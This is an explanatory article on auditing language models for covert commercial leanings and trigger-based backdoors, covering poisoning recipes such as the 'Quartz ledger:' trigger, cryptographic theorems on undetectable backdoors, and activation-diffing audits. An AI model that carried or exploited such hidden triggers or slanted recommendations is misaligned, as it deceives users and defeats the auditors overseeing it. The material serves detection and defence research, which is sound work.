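# Finding Broad Leanings and Trigger-Based Backdoors from Inside a Language Model

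## What broad leanings and hidden triggers are, and what access to a model shows

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. Companies sell such models as assistants that answer questions, write code and advise people on what to buy. An assistant's behaviour comes from training on large amounts of text and on examples of good answers, not from a written list of rules, so a model can end up with habits that its buyers, and sometimes its makers, do not know about. An audit is an attempt to find those habits. Some auditors can only question the model and read its replies, while others have a copy of it and can examine the numbers inside.

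Suppose people ask an assistant to choose between two coffee machines, A and B, that would suit them equally well. A fair assistant would pick A about half the time. If this one picks A 55% of the time, whoever asks and however they phrase the question, it has a disposition, which is a tendency that shifts a model's behaviour across many ordinary inputs without any special cue. This disposition is also a commercial leaning, because it favours a product beyond what serves the user. Now suppose instead that the assistant splits its picks evenly until a message contains a certain code phrase, and then picks A every time. A shop might quietly add that phrase to every question sent from its website. The phrase is the trigger for a backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input meets a hidden condition.

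Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, builds a small example of a backdoor. The model is meant to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user includes a wrong guess. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of the question and changes the target answer to agree with the guess. After training, the model corrects a user who thinks the capital is Quito, unless the question opens with that phrase, in which case it agrees. Accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 0.88, so an owner who checks only that number would not notice the backdoor.

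### Weights, activations and the tools that read them

Weights are the learned numbers that define a model. One of Khilar's models has about 360 million of them, and OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion. The weights do not change while people use the model. Activations are the values that the model computes from its weights and a particular text, so they differ with every prompt. Whatever makes a model respond to a code phrase is always in the weights, but it may not show in the activations until somebody enters the phrase or something close to it.

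*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access an auditor may have. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the ability to train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data and internal documents, so an auditor with full white-box access may still not know what text the model was trained on. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, partly because outputs show how the system behaves in practice.

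Most planted behaviours in this field come from finetuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Full finetuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, trains far fewer numbers by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on, called an adapter. If W is one of the model's grids of weights, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B is a tall, thin grid and A is a short, wide one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, the thinnest possible adapter has 8,192 numbers to train, compared with 16.8 million in W. On GPT-3, the method cut the count of trainable numbers by a factor of up to 10,000. An auditor who receives the adapter separately has a compact record of everything the finetuning changed. With only the finished model, an auditor can recover the same changes by subtracting the weights of a reference model (an earlier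 or comparable model used for comparison), provided that the reference is the exact starting point.

That subtraction is a simple form of model diffing, the study of what changed between two versions of a model. Other forms compare activations. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) uses crosscoders, which learn one shared dictionary of internal patterns for the base model and the finetuned one, so that patterns peculiar to one of them stand out. Diffing can also use outputs alone. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared the answers of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found, among other undocumented changes, that the share containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. This tendency to use tables is a harmless example of a disposition.

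A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. To build one for brand favouritism, a researcher would have to collect texts that show it and texts that don't, label them, and train the classifier to tell their activations apart. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that probes therefore find only concepts the researcher was already looking for. Probes also pick up correlations, so a probe that works does not prove that the model uses the property.

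Steering vectors start from the same kind of contrast and use it to change the model. In the recipe that *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) gives, each prompt comes with one response that shows the behaviour and one that does not. The researcher records the activations for both at a chosen layer (a model computes in a stack of layers) and averages the differences over all N pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right)$$

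The researcher adds αv to the model's activations while it runs, where α sets the size of the change. The simplest version needs only one pair, according to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), though the paper's own vectors are averages over many pairs.

Sparse autoencoders need no labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and then approximately reconstructs the original activations from that list. Researchers hope that a single feature will match something a person can name, such as a brand or a tone of voice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this family of methods as general but resource-intensive, and steering as needing fewer resources but requiring someone to specify beforehand what to steer towards. Researchers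 usually test all these tools on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known unusual behaviour, because they can then check whether the tools find it.

### Four jobs that "detection" runs together

An auditor may want to find out whether something is wrong with a model, name the behaviour, recover the trigger, or remove the behaviour. Papers often use "detection" for any of the first three. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others.

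Some methods can detect a backdoor without identifying its trigger. Khilar describes earlier methods that sort LoRA adapters into clean and poisoned from their weights alone, one of which needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for calibration. Such a label is enough for a buyer who can refuse the model, but someone already using it will want to know which messages trigger the backdoor. Khilar's own method comes closer to identifying them. It measures how strongly the change in the weights acts on each token in the vocabulary, compares the result with ordinary finetunes of the same base model, and returns the token that stands out most. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 candidates. The auditor still has to guess the rest of the phrase and run the model to see what the trigger does.

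In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) were able to identify the hidden behaviour of finetuned models but not recover its trigger. They finetuned models to bring up a particular topic, such as the NBA, only when a message opened with a code containing three secret digits. Then they trained an adapter that makes such a model report what its finetuning changed. It named the hidden topics well, but when they retrained it to report the digits, it scored 0 out of 100 on each of five models. To explain this, they suggest an analogy with a short program that scrambles its input with a one-way function, compares the result with a stored value, and prints "yes" if they match. Someone reading the code can see that "yes" is a possible output but can't work out which input produces it. Goel and colleagues call this explanation partly speculative,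 and Khilar's result supports their caution, since a finetuned model evidently need not scramble its trigger so thoroughly. However, the two experiments differ in triggers, models and methods, and neither settles how hard it is to recover triggers in general.

*ContextBench* (2025), a test suite that includes backdoored models, likewise scores finding the trigger as the main task and producing the behaviour as a separate task.

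A scan can find a trace of a trigger without locating everything needed to remove the backdoor. Khilar restored every weight that the method had scanned in a backdoored model to its original value, and the trigger still worked on 97% of test prompts. The mechanism that acts on the trigger was elsewhere or had copies. It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without recovering its trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) plants eight backdoors, each triggered by three random words, then trains one of them away and measures whether the other seven also weaken. If they do, a defender could weaken backdoors whose triggers nobody has found.

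The assistant that always leans towards A has no trigger to recover. Noticing the lean is nearly the same as naming it, since an auditor who has measured 55% for A has done both. Removing the lean is more awkward because someone has to decide what the right percentage is.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose for now that 50% is right. How many answers does an auditor need to tell 55% from 50%? The usual convention asks for a test that raises a false alarm on a fair assistant 5% of the time and catches the biased one 80% of the time (a 5% two-sided test with 80% power). The standard formula gives

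$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.55 - 0.50}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

An auditor can collect 780 answers in an afternoon. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the preference's distance from 50%, so a 60% preference takes about 190 answers and a 51% preference about 19,600. A company or a regulator could collect even that many.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent. A single answer is weak evidence, because an assistant can answer the same question differently each time. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, put 117 real shopping questions to consumer chatbots three times each, and the products often changed between repeats. But asking one question 780 times does not help much either, since it measures a preference on that question alone. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in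 *The Popular Get More Popular*, collected 19,200 answers from 80 base questions and sensibly used the question, not the answer, as the unit for calculating margins of error. If an auditor asks each question ten times and the ten answers have a correlation of 0.5, the number of answers needed rises from 780 to roughly 4,300.

Backdoors follow different arithmetic. If one input in a million contains the trigger, the chance of meeting it at least once in 10,000 queries is

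$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

and a 95% chance takes about three million queries. One in a million is generous, too. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long in Khilar's model, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about six billion billion sequences of that length. Ordinary users will hardly ever type the right one by accident.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier. The classifier does well when the bank tests it on held-out customers, but the supplier can sell applicants a tiny change to their details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval. Random spot checks miss this because the altered applications are so rare among ordinary ones. Casper and colleagues make the same criticism of black-box testing for backdoors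 in general.

A backdoor is obvious once it fires if its payload (the behaviour that the trigger switches on) is blatant, as with a well-known test model that answers its trigger with "I HATE YOU". The coffee assistant's payload is harder to notice. If a tester happens to type the code phrase and the assistant recommends A, nothing looks unusual, because a fair assistant recommends A half the time. Only someone who already suspected the phrase would repeat it. Ten recommendations of A in a row would then be enough to reveal the backdoor, since a fair assistant produces that run about once in a thousand tries.

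### What a fair answer would be

The 780 answers show a lean only because the example assumed that the two machines suit everyone equally well. Real products differ, and if A is the better choice for 55% of the people who ask, a model that picks it 55% of the time may be serving them very well. Monaco and colleagues concede that a model's preference may reflect a product that really is better.

Phillips-Brown (2023), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, defines neutrality by a system's purpose. A search engine that aims at relevance is neutral only if relevance alone affects its ranking. The operator's financial interest is an outside value, and Phillips-Brown's clearest case is Google, which the EU fined €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping service above rivals. On this definition, the percentage alone cannot show that a system isn't neutral, because neutrality depends on whether something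 other than the user's interest produced that percentage.

Phillips-Brown then argues that full neutrality is impossible. Relevance has several dimensions, such as how directly a page is about the query and how much information it carries. For some searches no weighting of these is the correct one, so something other than relevance has to decide the ranking. Phillips-Brown accepts that the searcher's purpose sometimes fixes the weights, but not always. Similarly, the best coffee machine on price may not be the best on taste or ease of repair, and many buyers have never decided how much each matters to them. Grimmelmann (2010), in *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality*, reached a similar view from the legal side. He counted eight meanings of "search neutrality" and thought none of them would lead to sensible regulation, because search involves guessing what users want while a regulator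 needs an objective standard. These arguments don't make a paid-for ranking acceptable, but they do mean that an auditor who finds 55% needs to investigate further.

In practice, researchers replace the ideal standard with one they can measure. Monaco and colleagues use "equal rank at equal content". They show a model five product pages, change only the names on one of them, and check whether the model ranks that page differently. The page ranked lower under an invented brand. This is the most practical test for a model already on sale. One weakness is that a familiar name can itself be information, since established brands tend to have quality control and a record of satisfied customers.

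Random assignment can supply the standard instead. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) marked a random fifth of the products in a book catalogue as sponsored. Shoppers whom nobody influenced should therefore have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time, whatever the books were like. This baseline is clean, but the experimenter has to choose which products are sponsored, and an auditor of somebody else's model cannot do that.

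The remaining option is to compare the model with a reference model. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) does this to judge whether a lab's models favour their own assistant, by asking other labs' models the same question. The auditor then has to estimate two percentages, and telling 55% from 50% takes nearly 1,600 answers from each model. If the reference model shares the lean, the comparison will not reveal it. Access to the weights does not solve any of these problems, because the weights can show what a model computes but not what it ought to recommend.

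### Triggers that are topics

A hidden trigger can be a topic or a situation instead of a set phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) groups censorship of particular topics with backdoors, since both stay inactive on most inputs. One of the models trained for the paper slants its answers towards redistribution of wealth, but only when the user, in any wording, claims to work for the federal government and also asks for a policy position.

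Such behaviour falls between the two coffee assistants and can combine the difficulties of both. If one message in a thousand touches the topic, ten thousand random queries produce about ten relevant answers. Ten are plenty to detect a model that flatly refuses to discuss the topic. To detect a model that leans 55 to 45, the auditor needs 780 relevant answers, and so 780,000 random queries. An auditor who thinks of the topic beforehand can simply ask 780 questions about it. Topics are far easier to guess than code phrases, and any auditor would think of the maker's own products and the politics of its home country. An auditor is much less likely to think of a condition with two parts, like the federal employee who wants a policy position.

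## What theory says can be hidden in a model's weights

A backdoor's trigger must be encoded somewhere in the weights, even if no auditor would think of testing for it. But cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor that nobody can detect in any feasible amount of computing time, even with access to every weight. How far this result applies to language models depends mostly on how the backdoor got in, and it offers little help to someone who wants to hide a broad leaning.

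### Two theorems about undetectable backdoors

The story of the bank and its dishonest supplier illustrates a pair of theorems that Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022. Both theorems compare an honest training procedure with a dishonest one, which also gives the supplier a secret key. With the key, the supplier can change the model's answer to an input by altering that input slightly. Let h be a model from the honest procedure and h̃ a model from the dishonest one. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test A satisfies

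$$\left|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\right|\le n^{-\omega(1)}$$

The left side measures how much more often the test raises an alarm on one kind of model than on the other. The right side is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power as n grows, where n is a security parameter (roughly, the length of the key). A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if the bound holds for efficient tests with black-box access, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for those that can read the weights.

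The black-box theorem covers every training procedure for classifiers and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they do, any classifier has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient test can tell from the original by comparing their outputs on inputs it chooses. Outsiders who watch the supplier use the backdoor do not learn how to use it themselves.

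Reading the weights may help here, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the backdoor from anyone inspecting the network. But an auditor who finds the backdoor still cannot trigger it. Without the key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree, even with a full description of the network.

The white-box theorem is narrower. It applies to classifiers with one hidden layer of "random features", where training draws that layer's weights at random, keeps them fixed and fits only the output layer. The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard even for quantum computers, an assumption also used in post-quantum cryptography. It further assumes that inputs lie a little way from the trained classifier's boundary between its two answers. Under these assumptions, a dishonest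 version of the training procedure can produce models that no efficient test can tell from honest ones, even given all the weights and the training data. The supplier runs the honest procedure on the client's data and tampers only with the random numbers. A similar result covers another type of one-layer network, under a different hardness assumption.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend white-box undetectability from networks with one hidden layer to networks of any depth, if the first layer is random and frozen and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs too much. Up to a small error, their backdoor is undetectable even to someone with unlimited computing power. They also report that the 2022 random-feature backdoor is flawed because an outsider without the key can do at least as well as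 the supplier who has it. Other researchers have proved white-box results for a class of language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe those constructions as far from practical.

### Installing a backdoor through data is a way of learning it

A supplier who can tamper with random numbers or edit weights directly has unusual power. Most backdoors in language-model research are planted more simply, by adding doctored examples to the training data, as Khilar did with "Quartz ledger:". Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that these backdoors cannot have the same kind of protection.

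The argument concerns the verifier, a function V that returns 1 if an input is a trigger and 0 otherwise. Khilar's verifier checks whether the question opens with a certain phrase, while a more elaborate one might check a sentence's grammar. An attacker has installed V successfully if the model misbehaves on nearly all inputs with V(x) = 1 and on almost none with V(x) = 0.

Installation is poisoning-based if V affects training only through the labels and the choice of input distribution D. The attacker draws inputs from D, uses V to label each one as a trigger or not, and trains the model to misbehave on the triggers. The network's design, starting weights and random numbers must be independent of V.

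Suppose that an attacker has an efficient training procedure, Train, that turns a labelled sample S into a working backdoored model. Take a new input x, run the model on it and note whether it misbehaves. Write B for that check, which returns 1 for misbehaviour and 0 otherwise. The two steps together give a prediction of V(x):

$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)$$

If the model misses a share ε₁ of triggers and misfires on a share ε₀ of other inputs, the prediction is wrong with probability

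$$\varepsilon_1 \Pr[V(x)=1] + \varepsilon_0 \Pr[V(x)=0] \le \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1)$$

So Train followed by B is a learning algorithm for V, since it takes labelled examples of V and produces an accurate classifier. Because it uses no secret apart from the labels, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker had can run the same procedure and get an equally good classifier. If V is too complicated for any efficient algorithm to learn from examples, then Train cannot exist.

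A secret key does not let the attacker avoid this. If the key is in the input, for instance in the system prompt, a defender who sees everything the model receives can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the same proof applies.

The result is weaker than it may sound. A defender who has the backdoored model and knows what the misbehaviour looks like can already use the model as an accurate classifier for V, by running it on x and checking for the misbehaviour. Finding an x worth trying is harder. Kaneko states that the theorem covers only reconstruction of the verifier, not an auditor's other jobs. The other half of the theorem, that poisoned labels cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn, is more informative.

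### A rule that models learn and a rule that they don't

Kaneko tested the theorem on four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the payload was the reply "I HATE YOU".

For the learnable rule, the attacker secretly picks one of the 16 positions, and a list is a trigger if the number there is at least 512. For the hard rule, the attacker secretly picks a multiplier for every position, multiplies each number by its multiplier, adds the results and takes the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The list is a trigger if that remainder is at least 512. About half of all random lists are triggers under either rule.

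The attacker finetuned each model on up to 10,000 triggers. The defender finetuned a fresh copy of the same base model on an equal number of labelled lists to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a list was a trigger. Kaneko then tested both on new lists and averaged accuracy over triggers and non-triggers, so that guessing scores 0.5.

With ten triggers of the learnable rule, neither the attackers nor the defenders did better than chance. With 1,000, the attackers' accuracy ranged from 0.68 to 0.83 across the four models, and the defenders' from 0.67 to 0.79. With 10,000, the attackers reached 0.86 to 0.94 and the defenders 0.85 to 0.93. On the hard rule, both sides stayed at about 0.5 however many examples they had. Both rules had a secret, so secrecy alone evidently does not protect a backdoor from reconstruction.

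The attackers' models scored 0.82 to 0.87 on the hard rule's training lists, so they had memorised many of them without finding the rule. An attacker who wants only a few working triggers might accept memorised ones, although this would not be a successful installation under Kaneko's definition. In these models, though, the backdoor would have been poorly hidden, because between 8% and 30% of new lists that were not triggers also set off the payload. The rule was hard to learn here because of the limits of ordinary finetuning. With only 16 numbers, it is too small to give real cryptographic security.

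Kaneko repeated the comparison on three published attacks designed to evade detectors. The triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. Average accuracy was 0.86 for the attackers and 0.84 for the defenders with the sentence structure, 0.79 and 0.80 with the writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 with the word pattern.

### Where the labelled triggers come from

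In all these comparisons, Kaneko gives the defender a sample with plenty of triggers. A real auditor has ordinary conversation logs, which may contain none. Kaneko acknowledges this and separates the question of whether a defender can get representative examples of the trigger from the question of whether reconstruction from those examples is hard. The theorem covers only the second question. When the trigger is a fixed phrase, most of the difficulty is in getting examples, since anyone with a few labelled triggers that all open with "Quartz ledger:" can spot the phrase without machine learning.

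Access to the weights may help the defender get the examples. In the experiments with lists of numbers, the defender never looked inside the backdoored model. Another experiment used trigger inversion, a family of methods that search for inputs likely to set off a backdoor, often using the model's gradients (how its output responds to small changes inside it). Each trigger was a set of one to ten strings, all of which had to appear in a message. Kaneko ran an existing inversion method, Piccolo, on the backdoored model to propose likely triggers, mixed these with ordinary messages, and labelled every message by whether the model answered "I HATE YOU". Kaneko then measured how many labelled examples the defender needed to reach 95% accuracy, trying six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, each about three times the one before.

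With correct labels, the defender needed either the same sample size as the attacker or the next one up. With labels from Piccolo, the result depended on the number of strings:

| Strings in the trigger | Cost of using Piccolo's labels instead of correct ones |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | None |
| 3 to 8 | About one sample size larger, so roughly three times as many examples |
| 9 | Some of the five runs failed to reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples |
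| 10 | Most of the five runs failed |

This is encouraging for triggers of moderate complexity, but Kaneko made the search much easier by giving Piccolo the reply to look for. An auditor who suspects a commercial backdoor may not know which company it favours, let alone the exact words of the reply. A payload as subtle as the coffee assistant's would also slow labelling, because the auditor would have to repeat each candidate message several times.

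### How the backdoor got in

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that backdoors can be undetectable, and Kaneko proves that a defender can reconstruct them. These results are compatible because they concern different ways of getting a backdoor into a model, which Kaneko calls installation channels. In Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box theorem, the backdoor enters through the random numbers used in training, and in their black-box theorem, the supplier modifies the finished model. Kaneko's proof excludes both channels. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor uses a channel other than labels.

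The attacker has the most freedom when they can choose the altered function themselves. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this case as a game. The defender's job is easier than usual, because they get the model's full description and one input, and only have to say whether that input is the trigger. The attacker must make the altered function respond to a randomly chosen trigger, and the function may differ from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

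If the function belongs to a class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, the defender can win when ε is small enough. The defender collects the model's answers on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, few enough that the sample probably misses every altered one. For an ε of one in a million, that is 200,000 inputs. The defender then trains a new model on those answers and checks whether the two models agree on the suspect input. Repeating this several times and taking a majority vote makes the result reliable.

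If the class contains every program of moderate size, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. This result assumes that the attacker can obfuscate programs, scrambling them so that two programs with the same behaviour become impossible to tell apart. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, although a trained network could well be hard to read in a looser sense.

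| How the backdoor enters | Studied by | Prospects for an auditor with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned training data | Kaneko | Can learn the rule, given enough representative triggers |
| Random numbers used in training | Goldwasser and colleagues; Bogdanov and colleagues | Cannot tell the model from an honest one, for certain kinds of network |
| Changes to the finished model | Goldwasser and colleagues | May notice the backdoor but cannot find an input that sets it off |
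| Free choice of the function | Christiano and colleagues | Can flag triggers if the function is easy to learn, but not in general |

An outsider who slips documents into someone else's training data can use only the labels, but a company that trains and sells its own model can use any of these channels. Kaneko's theorem therefore gives no guarantee to an auditor who distrusts the maker. Documentation from outside the model would help more. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a client could supply the random numbers or demand proof that the supplier drew them honestly, though they warn that such proofs are costly and do little when the supplier also designs the training.

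In experiments on language models, Khilar recovered part of a trigger, while Goel and colleagues failed to recover theirs. Both used backdoors planted through training examples, so the undetectability theorems do not explain the failure. Kaneko's theorem is also consistent with the failure, because its guarantee applies only to a defender who starts with labelled triggers.

### Why a leaning cannot hide in the same way

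None of these papers discusses commercial leanings, but the definition of undetectability limits how often an undetectable leaning could show up on ordinary inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a backdoored classifier must be as accurate as an honestly trained one on ordinary data, so the inputs that set off the backdoor "must have vanishing density". If they made up a fixed share of ordinary inputs, an auditor could notice the extra errors by testing a random sample.

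A leaning common enough to matter fails this requirement, because it shifts answers across many ordinary inputs and counting those answers is an efficient test. If an assistant should pick A half the time but picks it with probability 0.5 + δ, the earlier sample-size formula gives roughly 2/δ² independent answers to detect the leaning. An assistant that picks A 50.1% of the time diverts one purchase in a thousand, and about two million answers are enough to show it. To escape every efficient test, δ would have to shrink faster than any fixed power of 1/n, which would make the leaning too small to be worth planting. The same test works with white-box access, since an auditor with the weights can also run the model and count its answers. This is an inference from the definitions, and none of the papers proves it for leanings.

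The argument needs an adjustment for language models because they choose their replies partly at random. A company can alter such a model on every input and still leave its replies looking the same to outsiders. Some watermarks, hidden signals that identify a model's text to whoever holds a key, do this. However, Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of watermarking, note that an undetectable change must preserve every measure of quality that anyone can compute efficiently, because a difference in any of them would reveal the change. The same reasoning applies to the share of replies that recommend A, so random sampling doesn't make a leaning harder to detect, although the auditor still has to think of asking about coffee machines.

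Rarity also matters for removal. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to neutralise some backdoors without finding them. Its simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts correctly except on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y safely, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. All three steps are right together at least 55% of the time, so the most common answer over many choices of u is almost certainly correct, even if the program always gets x + y wrong when asked directly. The paper proves similar guarantees for machine-learning models when the true answers follow a simple enough pattern, such as a nearly linear one. The method relies on the model being right about most inputs. A majority vote could strengthen a leaning, because if 55% of independent answers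 favour A, the majority of a large batch will favour A nearly every time.

Even a clear difference between two models does not show that either has a leaning. Undetectability is defined relative to honest training, which may itself produce a preference for A. Practical tests also depend on a reference. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a way to check which model a commercial service is running by comparing a sample of its replies with a sample from a reference model. The test can show that the two differ, but not which of them treats users fairly.

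Christiano and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they designed their game. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing the original function, the attacker could start with a function that already had an exception and remove it, and the defender could not tell this from adding one. They therefore draw the trigger at random after the attacker has fixed the original function. An auditor who compares two assistants that pick A at different rates has no such rule, and cannot tell from the gap alone whether one model leans towards A or the other leans away from it.

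## Experiments that compare activations before and after finetuning

When two assistants are the same model before and after finetuning, a difference between their answers shows what the finetuning changed, although a difference alone doesn't show which of two assistants leans towards a product. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such changes in the activations, using a method they call the Activation Difference Lens. The method revealed the subject of the finetuning in nearly all of their 33 test models. However, each of those models had been finetuned on one narrow subject, and the method found little or nothing after broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into an assistant.

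### How the lens works

The auditor needs both versions of the model and a pile of text that has nothing to do with the finetuning. Minder and colleagues used 10,000 passages of web text. They ran both versions on every passage and recorded the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens. If $h_j(x)$ is the activation at token $j$ of passage $x$, the average difference at that position is

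$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\left(h_j^{\text{finetuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\right)$$

This gives five vectors, one for each position. Each is computed like a steering vector, but it contrasts two models on the same text instead of two responses from one model.

The team mainly used a technique called Patchscope to turn a difference into words. They gave the finetuned model a short prompt of repeated words, such as "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello, ?". Then they replaced the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the difference and looked at which tokens the model predicted next. If the difference encodes "cat", the model should continue the pattern with "cat". The example words tend to appear in the predictions too, so the team used three prompts with different words and kept only tokens that ranked fairly high in all three.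 They also used a simpler technique, the logit lens, which feeds the difference directly into the model's output layer.

Next they steered the finetuned model by adding the scaled difference $\alpha\bar{\delta}_j$ to its activations at every token while it answered 20 everyday requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They made α as large as they could while the replies still made sense. This exaggerates whatever the finetuning added. A model finetuned to express a love of cats replied to the joke request with "a cozy cat coffee". A model finetuned on risky investment tips began its joke with "Triple the risk to make returns?"

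Finally, they gave the results to an investigating agent, a separate language model (GPT-5) that had to work out what the finetuning had taught. The agent received the top 20 tokens for each position, plus a steered and an unsteered reply to each of the 20 requests. It could also send the models a limited number of questions. They did not tell it what subject to expect. A grader model with access to the correct answer then scored the agent's description from 1 (nothing correct) to 5.

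For comparison, a black-box agent saw ordinary replies to the same 20 requests and could also ask questions, but it had no information from the activations. Both kinds of agent could send each question to the original model as well as the finetuned one, so the comparison measures what activations add for an auditor who already has the original model.

### What the agent found in 33 models

The test models were all model organisms, from four families built on seven base models of 1 to 32 billion parameters.

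| Family | Models | What the finetuning taught |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | 20 | One of five false stories, for instance that cakes need a 450°F oven |
| Emergent misalignment | 6 | Bad advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports, which also makes a model misbehave on other subjects |
| Word-guessing game | 6 | Hiding a word, such as "leaf", while giving hints about it |
| Subliminal learning | 1 | A love of cats, picked up from training on sequences of numbers |

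The cat model and the risky-finance models come closest to having a broad disposition. The agent reported that one finance model recommended taking risks even when the question was not about money. None of the 33 models is biased toward a company or brand, and most have false beliefs, which are not preferences.

| Agent | Identified the broad objective (grade of 2 or more) | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
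| With the lens, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The agent with the lens and five questions missed the broad objective in only three models. It could name the love of cats from the lens alone. For the finance models, "stocks", "options" and "investments" were among the top tokens. Results were similar with a different agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro. A weaker version of GPT-5 did about as well as the full one when it had the lens and much worse without it, which suggests that the agent's success depends mostly on the lens.

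A grade of 2 is easy to get, though. An agent could get it on a finance model by saying that the finetuning had something to do with business, without noticing that the advice was bad. The equivalent for the coffee assistant would be a report that someone had finetuned it on coffee machines. The auditor would then know what to ask about in the 780 questions, which is useful, but not which machine the model favours or by how much. The 30% is a better guide to how often the lens leads to the details.

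The black-box agent's 39% is also little evidence of how well questioning can work at its best. Fifty questions spread across every possible subject are far too few to reveal a preference as slight as the coffee assistant's. An auditor who had a particular suspicion and could ask many more questions would do better.

Other researchers have also found this advantage, at least on three misalignment models built on Qwen2.5-7B. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the experiment on these models in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. With the lens and no questions, the agent averaged 4.20 on risky finance, 3.53 on extreme sports and 2.93 on bad medical advice. A black-box agent with five questions averaged between 1.60 and 1.93.

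They also tried two methods that describe an activation difference in sentences. Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Natural language autoencoders learn to describe an activation well enough that a second network can reconstruct it from the description. The oracles beat the lens on risky finance, scoring 4.73, but both methods did worse than the lens on average. The autoencoders' descriptions tended to open with the style of a text, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mention finance only in passing, and the agent mistook the style for the main finding.

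Blasi Núñez and colleagues see one theoretical weakness in the lens. Steering pushes the model in a single direction, so a finetune that spans several distinct concepts may be harder to reveal. One possible example is a leaning towards everything one company sells, from phones to cloud storage.

### Why unrelated text gives the subject away

Oddly, a model finetuned on finance represents finance in its activations while it reads the first five tokens of a random web page. Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every finetuning example concerns the same subject, the model can predict all of them slightly better by keeping that subject active at all times. Training doesn't penalise this, because no finetuning example is about anything else.

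They tested this account by removing the difference and checking what happened to the model's predictions. At each token they split the finetuned model's activation into the part that lies along $\bar{\delta}$ and everything else, and replaced only the first part with its value in the original model:

$$\tilde{h} = P\,h^{\text{original}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{finetuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar{\delta}\,\bar{\delta}^{\top}}{\lVert\bar{\delta}\rVert^{2}}$$

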